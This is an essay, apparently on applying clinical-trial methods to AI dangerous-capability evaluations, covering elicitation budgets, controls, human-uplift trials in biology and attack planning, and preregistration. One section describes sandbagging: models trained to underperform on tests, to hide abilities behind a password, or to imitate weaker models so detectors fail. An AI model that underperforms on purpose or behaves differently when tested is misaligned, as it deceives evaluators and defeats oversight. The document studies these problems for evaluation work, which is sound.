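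Evaluators can instead match their effort to a specified attacker. The European Union's code of practice takes a similar approach, requiring elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what potential misusers could do, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much an attacker could improve an agent within a given computing budget, instead of testing only the unmodified agent. Matching effort to an attacker connects the test to a threat model, so people can debate the attacker's resources rather than an arbitrary number of tokens.

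It can be costly, though. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker who makes 117 attempts at $85 each has less than a 10% chance of even one success, evaluators would need about 3,300 failures in a row, which would cost about $280,000. Whatever the price per attempt, they need roughly 28 times as many attempts as the attacker. For a state programme with $10 million to spend, that would mean spending about $280 million, which is impractical. Evaluators would do better to look for an easier skill that the attack requires and show that the model lacks it. They also have to guess who the attacker is, and the guess will go out of date as prices fall.

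Evaluators could also keep spending more until the gains level off. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. With this approach, evaluators don't need to know anything about the attacker, because if another tenfold increase in spending makes no difference, it doesn't matter much whether the attacker can afford it.

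The test itself can cause the levelling off. A time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of a long history will flatten the curve, as McFadyen and colleagues warn. Even a real plateau applies only to the kind of effort that the evaluators increased, so an agent that gains nothing from more tokens may still gain a great deal from a better tool.

Irregular proposes a related measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It falls as the budget grows and the agent starts to succeed, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that are unlikely to succeed. The minimum is a good estimate of what an attack would cost someone who wants many successes. The minimum is less useful for a rule-out claim, because the success rate may still be rising beyond that point, and an attacker who needs only one success may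 be willing to pay more.

The last norm is a safety allowance, which requires the measured result to fall far enough below the threshold to leave room for later improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that the European code's risk tiers include safety margins. METR would have evaluators declare that their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

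An allowance is the only one of these norms that directly accounts for effort nobody has made yet, but nobody knows how large it should be. If the upper limit on an agent's success rate is 4%, doubling it to 8% keeps the agent under a 10% threshold, while tripling it to 12% puts the agent over. A new tool might also raise a success rate from zero to 20%, which no multiplier would have predicted. METR suggests checking the allowance afterwards, by asking another team to improve the model's score and by comparing later performance with the projection. After several such checks, evaluators would at least know how large the error in their projections usually is.

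The norms are more useful together. Evaluators could set the budget at several times what the named attacker could spend, publish success rates for every budget up to that limit, and clear the model only if the success rate levels off some margin below the threshold. If they run out of money first, they can still report a weaker claim that states the budget. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to describe test conditions in enough detail for readers to judge how broadly the results apply.

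### Showing that the elicitation could have worked

Heart-rhythm studies include a drug with a known effect to check that the study could detect an effect if there were one. Evaluators can use a positive control too, most simply by including tasks that the model is known to solve. If an agent normally solves a task 90% of the time, it has about a 1% chance of succeeding in 6 or fewer of 10 attempts, so a result that low suggests that something in the test is broken. The network recommends a similar check against the developer's published scores, because a faulty or compressed copy of a model may do worse than the original.

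Other models can serve as controls for the test environment. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average, so success was clearly possible. This makes Kimi K3's failures more informative, and the earlier formula gives an upper limit of about 7% on its success rate for tasks like these. But a set-up that works for one model may suit another badly, so the controls can't show that this set-up drew out Kimi K3's best performance.

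A more demanding control is a model with a known hidden ability. Researchers train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then test whether evaluators without the password can find the ability. *The Elicitation Game* compared elicitation methods this way and found that *fine-tuning*, or further training on examples, worked best. Combining prompting techniques worked reasonably well on the password-locked models. But when researchers suppressed the abilities with a tougher method called circuit breaking, only fine-tuning and training against refusals succeeded.

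The choice of control therefore matters, as it does in heart-rhythm studies. A team that unlocks an easily recovered ability might still miss a well-hidden one. The number of controls matters too. If a team finds the hidden ability in all five test models, its true rate of finding such abilities could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it finds at least 90% of them, it would need to succeed on 29 models out of 29.

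### When a model underperforms on purpose

A model may also underperform on a test because its training has led it to, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Even if nobody trained it to fail, it may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested.

More attempts don't remove either problem. A model that fails whenever it detects a test will fail a larger test too, which makes the wrong answer look more certain. The network recommends reporting any case where a model says it is being tested, but warns that a model may detect a test without saying so.

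AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (December 2025) describes a contest between two of its teams. One team trained five models, some to underperform on certain tests and others as decoys. The other team tried ten methods of telling the two kinds apart. Reading the transcripts and using special prompts mostly failed, because the first team could train a model to imitate a weaker one very closely. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did better, until the first team added odd behaviours that caused false positives.

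Training worked best for recovering the hidden ability. The second team restored full performance in every case by training on a single correct solution from the test itself. The same training also improved the honest models, so a rise in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a rule-out claim, because evaluators mainly want to know how well the model can do, and an attacker with a stolen copy could train it too. AISI still wants to detect sandbagging, since a model that underperforms on purpose may be deceptive in other ways.

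Training also has limits. Perfect examples are hard to write for messy, open-ended tasks, and models that AISI trained to respond to a password may be unlike a model that developed the behaviour by itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the more basic worry that a model might do best with strategies no human would think to demonstrate. Training it to copy human solutions could then leave its score well below what it can do. Outside evaluators often can't train the model at all. If they can only send it prompts, they can report how it performed in their test, but they have much less basis for saying what it can't do.

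## Running randomised trials of human uplift

Most of the tests described so far measure what a model can do by itself. Human uplift trials compare people who can use a model with people who can't, and E9 applies more directly to these trials than to any other dangerous-capability evaluation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else, as it does with patients. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, investigators can attribute the difference to the model.

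*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The analysis plan follows E9(R1) and defines an estimand.

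### Choices in the design

A trial's participants have to represent the people its claim is about. Hong and colleagues accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial on planning attacks. The researchers mostly wanted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. They excluded people with more training because, they argued, experts can already plan an attack without a model. Excluding them is reasonable for a claim about novices, but such a trial can't support a claim about a threshold like Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns replacing rare experts.

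The tools the control group can use determine what the trial measures. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines, so their trial compares AI with no AI. A developer might prefer to give the control group last year's model to find out what the new one adds. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials, and one of them warned that moving reference points create a "boiling frog" problem. Small increases from one model to the next can add up unnoticed, as in biocreep, and a control group without AI avoids this.

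Time and training matter because people have to learn to use a chatbot. Participants in the Amazon trial had six hours to write a plan, while those in the laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues also gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups. Even so, some people in the model group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image to one. Someone with months of practice might get more help from the same model.

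For safety, investigators use stand-in tasks. Hong and colleagues chose harmless materials and separated the tasks so that nobody carried out a complete workflow. They also supplied the laboratory and reagents, which removed some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well a stand-in predicts performance on similar tasks, with an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example threshold. A stand-in could meet that threshold and still leave almost three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained, so meeting it is a weak basis for ruling out a catastrophe.

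ICH regards randomisation and blinding as the most important protections against bias, but participants can't be blind to whether they are using a chatbot. Those who have one may try harder, and the others may become discouraged. Investigators can still blind the people who score the results. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the samples and shuffled those from different groups together before anyone assessed them.

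Written plans are harder to disguise. Gupta and colleagues deleted remarks such as "the LLM told me", but writing style can also reveal that a model was used. In a trial of computer-based biology tasks, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) found that people with access to models wrote answers about 38 words longer and used step-by-step lists more often. An experienced grader could probably guess which group many of the answers came from.

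Finally, some participants ignore the model, and some people in the control group use one anyway. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without a model and 40% with one. If a quarter of the model group never opens it, that group's success rate falls to 35%. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses a chatbot, its rate rises to 24%. The trial will then show an uplift of 11 percentage points instead of 20.

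As in a drug trial, the main analysis normally keeps everyone in their assigned group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) recommends this, together with a second estimate of the effect on people whose use of the model depended on their assignment. The simplest method divides the measured uplift by the difference in use between the groups:

11 / (0.75 − 0.20) = 20 points

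This works if group assignment affects results only through use of the model, and if the model helps users in both groups equally. For a rule-out claim, evaluators should report both figures, because the diluted one favours the developer. Known contamination was rare in the laboratory trial. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use of AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend restricted laptops and an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can confess without penalty.

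### What the laboratory trial found

Hong and colleagues preregistered one primary endpoint, completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to +7.

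The models may therefore have more than doubled the success rate, even though the difference was not statistically significant. The interval does exclude both a threefold increase and the 21.6-point increase that the trial was designed to detect.

The trial had less power than its designers intended because they had expected the tasks to be easier. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, in which case about 75 people per group would give 90% power. The control group's success rate was 6.6%, and at that rate the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. ICH allows sponsors to check such assumptions partway through a long trial and enrol more patients, preferably without revealing which group is doing better. Hong and colleagues had assigned all their participants in a single batch,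 so they would have needed to start a second batch to add more.

The secondary results were more favourable to the models. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). But there were four secondary endpoints, one for each task after the first, and a Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value of 0.0125 or less. Hong and colleagues made no correction, arguing that each task tests a different skill. Omitting the correction seems right when the aim is to spot possible dangers, but the cell culture result still needs to be confirmed in another trial.

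They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps were measured on the same people, and anyone who reached a late step had passed the early ones. A Bayesian analysis, designed after the results were known, pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

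Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but were associated with a modest benefit. The primary endpoint supports the first claim if "substantially" means threefold or more. The claim of a modest benefit depends on secondary and exploratory results, which under E9 can suggest a benefit but not establish one.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less useful, while participants without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

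### Trials on computers and on paper

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, found a much larger effect with models of about the same generation. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%.

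The headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the success rates is about 3.5. The two measures are close when success is rare but can differ greatly when it is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% has an odds ratio of 4, although the success rate is only 1.6 times as high.

The assignment was also only partly random. Ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating in a fixed order between working with models and without them. The other 47 did the programming tasks, and each normally worked in only one condition. The result for written tasks therefore depends on ten people, however many questions they answered. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain by chance.

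Hong's participants had to do laboratory work by hand, while Zhang's only had to produce answers, which language models do best. A developer that ran only the computer trial might conclude that its model turns novices into competent virologists, but it might miss how much the model improves novices' knowledge if it ran only the laboratory trial.

In the Amazon trial, 527 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used a model. One group used a model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan with a search engine and revised it with a model on a second day. Before the trial, Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" as an improvement in any score that was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the scale. The improvement had to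 appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this definition.

Setting the rule in advance was an improvement on "meaningful uplift". But under the rule, the model is considered harmless by default, and each added condition makes it harder to raise an alarm. A model that was excellent at writing new plans but useless at revising old ones would not have raised one. The paper also reports no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large an uplift in biology the results are consistent with. In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further, updated its filters and repeated the test, and the new version stayed below the thresholds.

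Gupta and colleagues used a second criterion, based on how often past plots had led to an attack. This set the threshold at 7% for radiological weapons (3 of 42 plots) and 55% for chemical weapons (214 of 387). The experts gave radiological plans written with a model an average 23% chance of delivering the weapon, which exceeded the threshold. They gave chemical plans 11%, which fell below the chemical threshold but would have exceeded the radiological one. Using historical rates ties the threshold to real events, but it makes the test strictest for the weapons that plotters have most often failed to use. The radiological rate is also uncertain, because 3 of 42 is compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 20%.

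| Trial | Participants | Main outcome | Fixed in advance? | Effect (95% interval) | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing three laboratory tasks | Yes, preregistered | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | No substantial increase in completion, modest benefit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | Main text mentions no preregistration | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Substantial uplift |
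| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Expert scores for attack plans | Yes, criteria set beforehand | No intervals reported | Material uplift in one domain of four |

Most earlier trials were smaller, according to Gupta and colleagues' summary. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found no significant effect (*p* = 0.64). OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 the same year had 100 participants, half of them experts, and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Anthropic's 2025 trial had 8 to 10 people in each condition. Participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. The summary lists no statistical test for these ratios, and with so few people either could be far from the true value.

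### A framework for harmful uplift

The framework that Vaccaro and colleagues set out in January 2026 would have ruled out most of these designs. They define uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

Investigators first choose the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as *U* ≥ 5. They then recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it at a 5% error rate. If the result isn't significant, they may claim safety only after an equivalence test shows that the uplift lies within limits they set in advance. The framework adds a third condition, in which the model does the task alone.

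The required sample size depends mostly on how much uplift counts as a concern. With a success rate of 6.6% in the control group, as in the laboratory trial, detecting a fivefold uplift takes roughly 50 people per group, a twofold uplift about 530, and a 1.5-fold uplift about 1,800. The laboratory trial was therefore large enough for the framework's example. Because the trial's upper limit for uplift was 2.62, a developer could have claimed to have ruled out a fivefold uplift for these tasks and models, but not a twofold one.

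A fixed ratio doesn't suit every task. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so even a model that helped everyone succeed would have had an uplift of only 1.8. If nobody in the control group succeeds, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial it may be luck. With a true success rate of 6.6%, a control group of ten has about an even chance of containing no successes, and one success in the model group would trigger the warning. Investigators should therefore set the limit both as a ratio and in percentage points, and report an interval for each.

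*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 recommendations, including a single primary outcome, graders who agree well with one another, and the same interface for both groups apart from the AI. It also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. This 0.5% threshold conflicts with the framework's 5%. Suppose a harmful model raises the success rate from 10% to 30%. A trial with 98 people per group has 95% power to detect this at the 5% level but only about 79% at the 0.5% level, so the chance of missing the danger rises from 5% to about 21%.

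The stricter level makes sense when a company claims its product makes workers more productive, or when a developer claims its model is safe. In a search for harmful uplift, the stricter level, like strict corrections for multiple tests, protects the developer from false alarms but puts the public at greater risk because real uplift is easier to miss.

RAND's *Preliminary Suggestions for Rigorous GPAI Model Evaluations* (2025) covers evaluations of general-purpose AI more broadly. According to the summary in *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND found weak links between tests and the abilities they are meant to measure, inconsistent measurement of real-world risk, and results that others can't reproduce. RAND recommends practices from psychology, economics and biology for each stage of an evaluation, from design to documentation. These are sensible but too general for an investigator to work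 out how many people to recruit.

### Objections to uplift trials

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses. After a small laboratory pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that investigators should describe in detail how AI changes people's work. They saw no current "go/no-go" decision that needs a single unambiguous answer. Description is valuable, because readers can learn more about the models from Hong's step-by-step records than from nine successes. But companies make go/no-go decisions whenever they release a model, and Amazon used its trial in one. E9 allows both exploratory and hypothesis-testing studies, provided that nobody presents an exploratory one as proof of safety.

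A more practical objection is that models change before trials can finish. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week laboratory trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 followed four days before the end. Hong and colleagues gave participants both models as they came out, so the trial measured the effect of access to the best models available that summer instead of any one model. They published in February 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since. Companies also sometimes change a model without announcing it. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed a model refusing more requests than before while their team was still designing its study.

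Developers can solve part of this problem by guaranteeing investigators a fixed version for the length of the trial. They can also give investigators access before release, as Amazon did. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest saving time by sharing libraries of tasks and by using AI agents to find faults in a study before people take part. An agent could find ambiguous instructions in a computer task, but it couldn't have revealed how hard novices would find the laboratory work. The interviewees also mention comparing early and late users when a company releases a product in stages. That suits studies of productivity better than studies of weapons, because companies shouldn't release a dangerous model in order to measure its risks.

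Volunteers also differ from attackers. Students paid by the hour have less reason to persist than a determined attacker, and they stop after four hours. Investigators can offer bonuses for success, but that gives the control group a reason to cheat. But the volunteers in the laboratory trial also had equipment and supplies that many attackers would lack. These differences affect the success rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

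The most serious objection is that a model's effect on a few people may matter more than its average effect. Suppose a model makes no difference to 98% of novices but enables the other 2% to succeed where they would have failed. The average uplift is two percentage points. With a control rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 2,200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Yet among 1,000 people attempting an attack, the same uplift would mean 20 more successes.

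Investigators could look for such people by analysing skilled participants separately, but according to *Principles and Guidelines*, detecting a difference in effect between groups takes about four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. Running a separate trial only for people with the relevant skills, with its own threshold, would be cheaper. The framework's third condition also helps. In Zhang's trial, models working alone often outscored the novices using them. When that happens, evaluators should base a rule-out claim on the model's own score, because a more skilled user could do at least as well by copying the model's answers. This doesn't work for laboratory tasks that a model can't carry out by itself.

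Vaccaro and colleagues accept that nobody can run a large trial for every new model. They propose to predict uplift from benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials:

*U* = β₁*BM*₁ + β₂*BM*₂ + … + β*ₙBMₙ*

Each *BM* is a score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in that score. Developers would then run a full trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift exceeds a limit.

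There are too few trials yet to fit such an equation, and they use different tasks, participants and measures of success. The mid-2025 models had strong biology scores but produced no clear uplift in the laboratory, so an equation fitted to computer tasks would probably have overestimated uplift there. An equation fitted to the laboratory trial could underestimate uplift from a newer model that is better at guiding people through practical work. Investigators could start by repeating one set of laboratory tasks with several models of different strengths, including some old ones, to test directly whether higher benchmark scores go with greater uplift.

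## Fixing the plan in advance and reporting departures from it

Hong and colleagues *preregistered* the primary endpoint of their laboratory trial, meaning they deposited their plan, with a date that others can check, before they collected the data. Readers can therefore be sure that the trial's main result was the one that showed no clear uplift. Without preregistration, someone could have presented the uplift in cell culture among regular attenders as the main finding, and outsiders could not have known that it wasn't the planned one.

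### From protocol to report

Under ICH E9, sponsors fix their plans in stages. They first write a protocol that outlines the confirmatory analysis and how they will handle problems they can foresee. The responsible staff, including the trial's statistician, approve the protocol and any later amendments. Sponsors can then set out the technical details of each calculation in a separate *statistical analysis plan*.

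Once the data are in, the statisticians carry out a *blind review*, in which they examine the data without knowing which patients received the drug. They decide which patients or measurements to exclude, define outliers, and check that the planned methods suit the data. It is hard for them to favour the drug because they don't know which group a decision will help. They then finalise the analysis plan before anyone reveals the groups, and the sponsor records the dates of both steps.

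If the blind review leads the sponsor to change a main feature of the protocol, the sponsor has to write an amendment. Analyses added by such an amendment can still count as confirmatory. For smaller changes, updating the analysis plan is enough. The final report accounts for every patient who entered the trial and separates decisions made during the blind review from those made after it. ICH accepts that some changes are unavoidable but wants sponsors to explain them and examine their effect.

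AI evaluators could copy these stages. Before testing, they can fix the threshold, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the effort they will put into elicitation. They still have to tune the prompt on tasks set aside for that purpose, so they can record its exact wording in a second dated document, after tuning but before anyone runs the final tasks. They can also copy the blind review: if a software fault affects an attempt, someone who can't see whether the attempt succeeded can decide whether to disqualify it.

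### Data monitoring committees

In some trials, somebody has to look at the results before the end, for example to check that the drug isn't killing people. The sponsor can give this job to an *independent data monitoring committee*, whose members include clinical scientists and statisticians. The committee reviews the safety data and the most important efficacy results at intervals, then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The people running the trial don't learn which group is doing better.

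ICH wants the committee to have written procedures and to keep records of its meetings, including the interim results, so that others can review them after the trial. If the sponsor's employees sit on the committee, its procedures should define their role, such as whether they can vote, and control what they tell the company.

An AI developer could appoint a similar group to watch the results on the final tasks. The engineers would see only the scores on the tuning tasks. The developer could still ignore the group's advice, but the group's recommendations and their dates would be on record.

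### What registration changed in medicine

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been registered in advance, only 2 (8%) did. Twelve of the later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so more of them might have been reported as successes if the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after the trial.

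The drop is too large to be chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused it. Ordinary care for heart disease was improving, so new drugs had less room to improve outcomes. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first, and journals were adopting stricter reporting standards at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin found no change in industry sponsorship or the use of placebos that would explain the drop, but they couldn't rule out every other explanation.

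Studies of switched outcomes give more direct evidence, because they compare each trial with its own plan. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) found that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of 147 adequately registered trials. The researchers could judge the effect of the change in 23 trials, and in 19 of those the change favoured a statistically significant result.

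Registration also does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and added about five undeclared new outcomes. The team sent correction letters for 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

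### Why AI evaluations are more exposed

A drug company that dislikes a result needs new patients, and often years, to run another trial. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another run with an AI agent may take seconds and cost cents. Ordinary benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. In an experiment with agents, researchers can also change the prompt, the model version, the number of retries, the grader and the rule for refusals, and they need not report the versions they discarded in the published paper.

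Vaccaro tested how much this matters with 2,430 versions of one experiment. The experiment measured whether language models show *anchoring*, people's tendency to make estimates too close to a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all appeared to show the effect and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

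Evaluators can easily bias a rule-out test by excluding attempts after seeing the results. Suppose they plan to clear an agent if it succeeds at most three times in 76 attempts, and it succeeds five times. They check those five successes, decide two of the networks were misconfigured, and repeat both attempts. If the agent fails both repeats, it has only three successes and passes the test. The networks may have been misconfigured, but nobody checked the 71 failures for faults that held the agent back. If evaluators always repeated two successes when an agent was about to fail the test, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would pass about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

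### The case for preregistering experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the computing budget and how they will treat refused or malformed answers. If a language model grades the results, they also fix its version and instructions. They disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and state that data collection hasn't begun. A plan can have stages, with a rule such as switching to harder questions if the pilot score is above 90%.

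Vaccaro argues that cheap, fast experiments need preregistration because researchers can keep searching until they find a version that works. Some economists have argued the opposite, that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others think publishing the code is enough because anyone can then rerun the experiment, but the code for the final version doesn't reveal the discarded ones, and reviewers rarely have time to look for alternatives. Publishing the code is even less adequate for dangerous-capability evaluations, because outsiders often have neither the test questions nor a model without safeguards.

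Researchers can answer another objection, that any single registered version is arbitrary, by registering a set of versions and a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case. Using the worst case would suit a claim that rules out a capability, since attackers will use whichever prompt works best. A plan can also specify a quantity to estimate and the method of estimating it, instead of a hypothesis test.

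Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory, which addresses some people's worry that following a plan will make researchers miss surprises. In tests for dangerous capabilities, though, a developer should act if an agent breaks into a system, even if the test was unplanned. An agent's failure in an unplanned test is much weaker evidence, because the evaluators may have tried several tests and reported the one it failed.

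Vaccaro's weakest reply concerns cheating. A researcher can try hundreds of versions, register the one that worked, and lie about the rest. The template makes lying riskier by creating a record, but the record is reliable only if the researcher fills it in honestly.

Preregistration can also prevent honest mistakes. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes interviews with machine-learning researchers who tried a short preregistration template. Without it, several of them might have overestimated or underestimated how well their models do on new data. In the coding study *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the researchers fixed their criteria before any paid run and never repeated a run that had produced a valid result. One run failed to produce a valid result in four attempts. Before the fifth, which also failed, they wrote in their log of departures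 that they would record the result as missing if the run failed again.

### A plan for a model that did not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) offers a better defence against *p-hacking*, which means changing an analysis until the result is significant. Researchers develop their method on current models and register it with precise rules for which future models qualify. They then run it on the first qualifying model to come out. They can't tune their prompts to that model beforehand because it doesn't exist yet when they register. For the companies in the study, the average wait for a qualifying model would have been about two weeks.

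The team tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, language models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the team assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time. The team used 11 set-ups for each task and counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

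They registered the plan on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Seven of the 22 combinations of task and set-up had produced a false effect on GPT-5.4, the last model before registration. In the confirmatory result, six of those seven false effects disappeared on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that disappears runs from about 42% to nearly 100%.

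Thomas and colleagues also tested five later models as exploratory follow-ups. Their headline figures pool all 20 models, 14 of which came out before the registration. In these pooled figures, 73.9% of false effects disappeared on the next model in the review task and 72.7% in the diary task.

The diary figure is weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, a model would have to pick the second day 59% of the time for a significant result, and only two of the false effects were that large. If every answer were a coin flip, a set-up would reach 53% in about 31% of runs, so about 69% of false effects would disappear on any repeat. Many of the false effects that the method stopped may therefore have been due to chance, and new data could also have exposed them. Waiting for the next model prevents researchers from choosing their errors, but false effects can still arise by chance. Grok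 4.20 produced four that GPT-5.4 had not.

A developer that has to assess a particular model can't test a later one instead, but it can use what it learned from earlier models to register its plan before training finishes. The plan should still leave room for tuning, because a prompt that suited an older model may bring out less of the new one's ability.

### A published list of departures

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much readers can learn from a plan that the researcher didn't follow exactly. The study tested six models on 60 medical scenarios in which too much caution could harm the patient. Many came in pairs, with a patient asking in one version and a doctor in the other. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how much necessary information it left out. The gap is the patient version's score minus the doctor version's, so a positive gap means that the model withheld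 more from the patient.

GPT-5.2 sometimes returned a blank answer, almost always to a doctor. The registered plan excluded blank answers, but the main analysis gave each one a 4, the worst score. The choice reversed the result for this model:

| Rule for blank answers | Patient average | Doctor average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as 4 (as run) | 1.09 | 1.61 | −0.52 |
| Exclude (as registered) | 0.94 | 0.53 | +0.41 |

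Only 18 blank answers made the difference, 17 of them to doctors. Either rule is defensible. A doctor who gets a blank answer has received no help, so a score of 4 describes what happened. But nearly all the blank answers in the main run had used up the 2,048-token limit, so a higher limit might have produced good answers. The registration doesn't establish which rule is better, but it does establish which result is confirmatory.

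The departures also affected the study's first hypothesis, that each model's typical omission score is above 0.5. The analysis as run supported this for all six models. The registered analysis, which excludes blank answers and averages the scores for each scenario, supported it for every model except GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.08).

Gringras lists these and other departures in a table. The largest may be that 540 of the 785 scores in the main analysis came from a pilot, although the plan excluded pilot data. Gringras also never did a planned check of the main grader against physicians. The headline result, an average gap of 0.38 across five models (*p* = 0.003), comes from a test that Gringras added later. The registered tests, one for each model, found a significant gap in three of the five. Under E9's rule, the added test would be exploratory. Readers can tell because Gringras published both the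 plan and the departures, which is more than most AI evaluators do.

### What evaluation reports should disclose

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests, in August 2025. Developers who follow it state whether they decided before or after a test which scores would rule a capability in or out, and what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion.

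That second requirement earns half a point. For the full point, the report must also state whether the developer registered those conditions, publicly or with a credible third party. A developer could apparently get the full point by admitting that it had registered nothing, because STREAM grades how well a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. The admission would still be useful to readers.

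McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a company will raise a model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. Outsiders could check such a rule, and could criticise it before the test. For example, they could point out that a model that raised novices' success by 60 points but met no other condition would stay in the lower tier.

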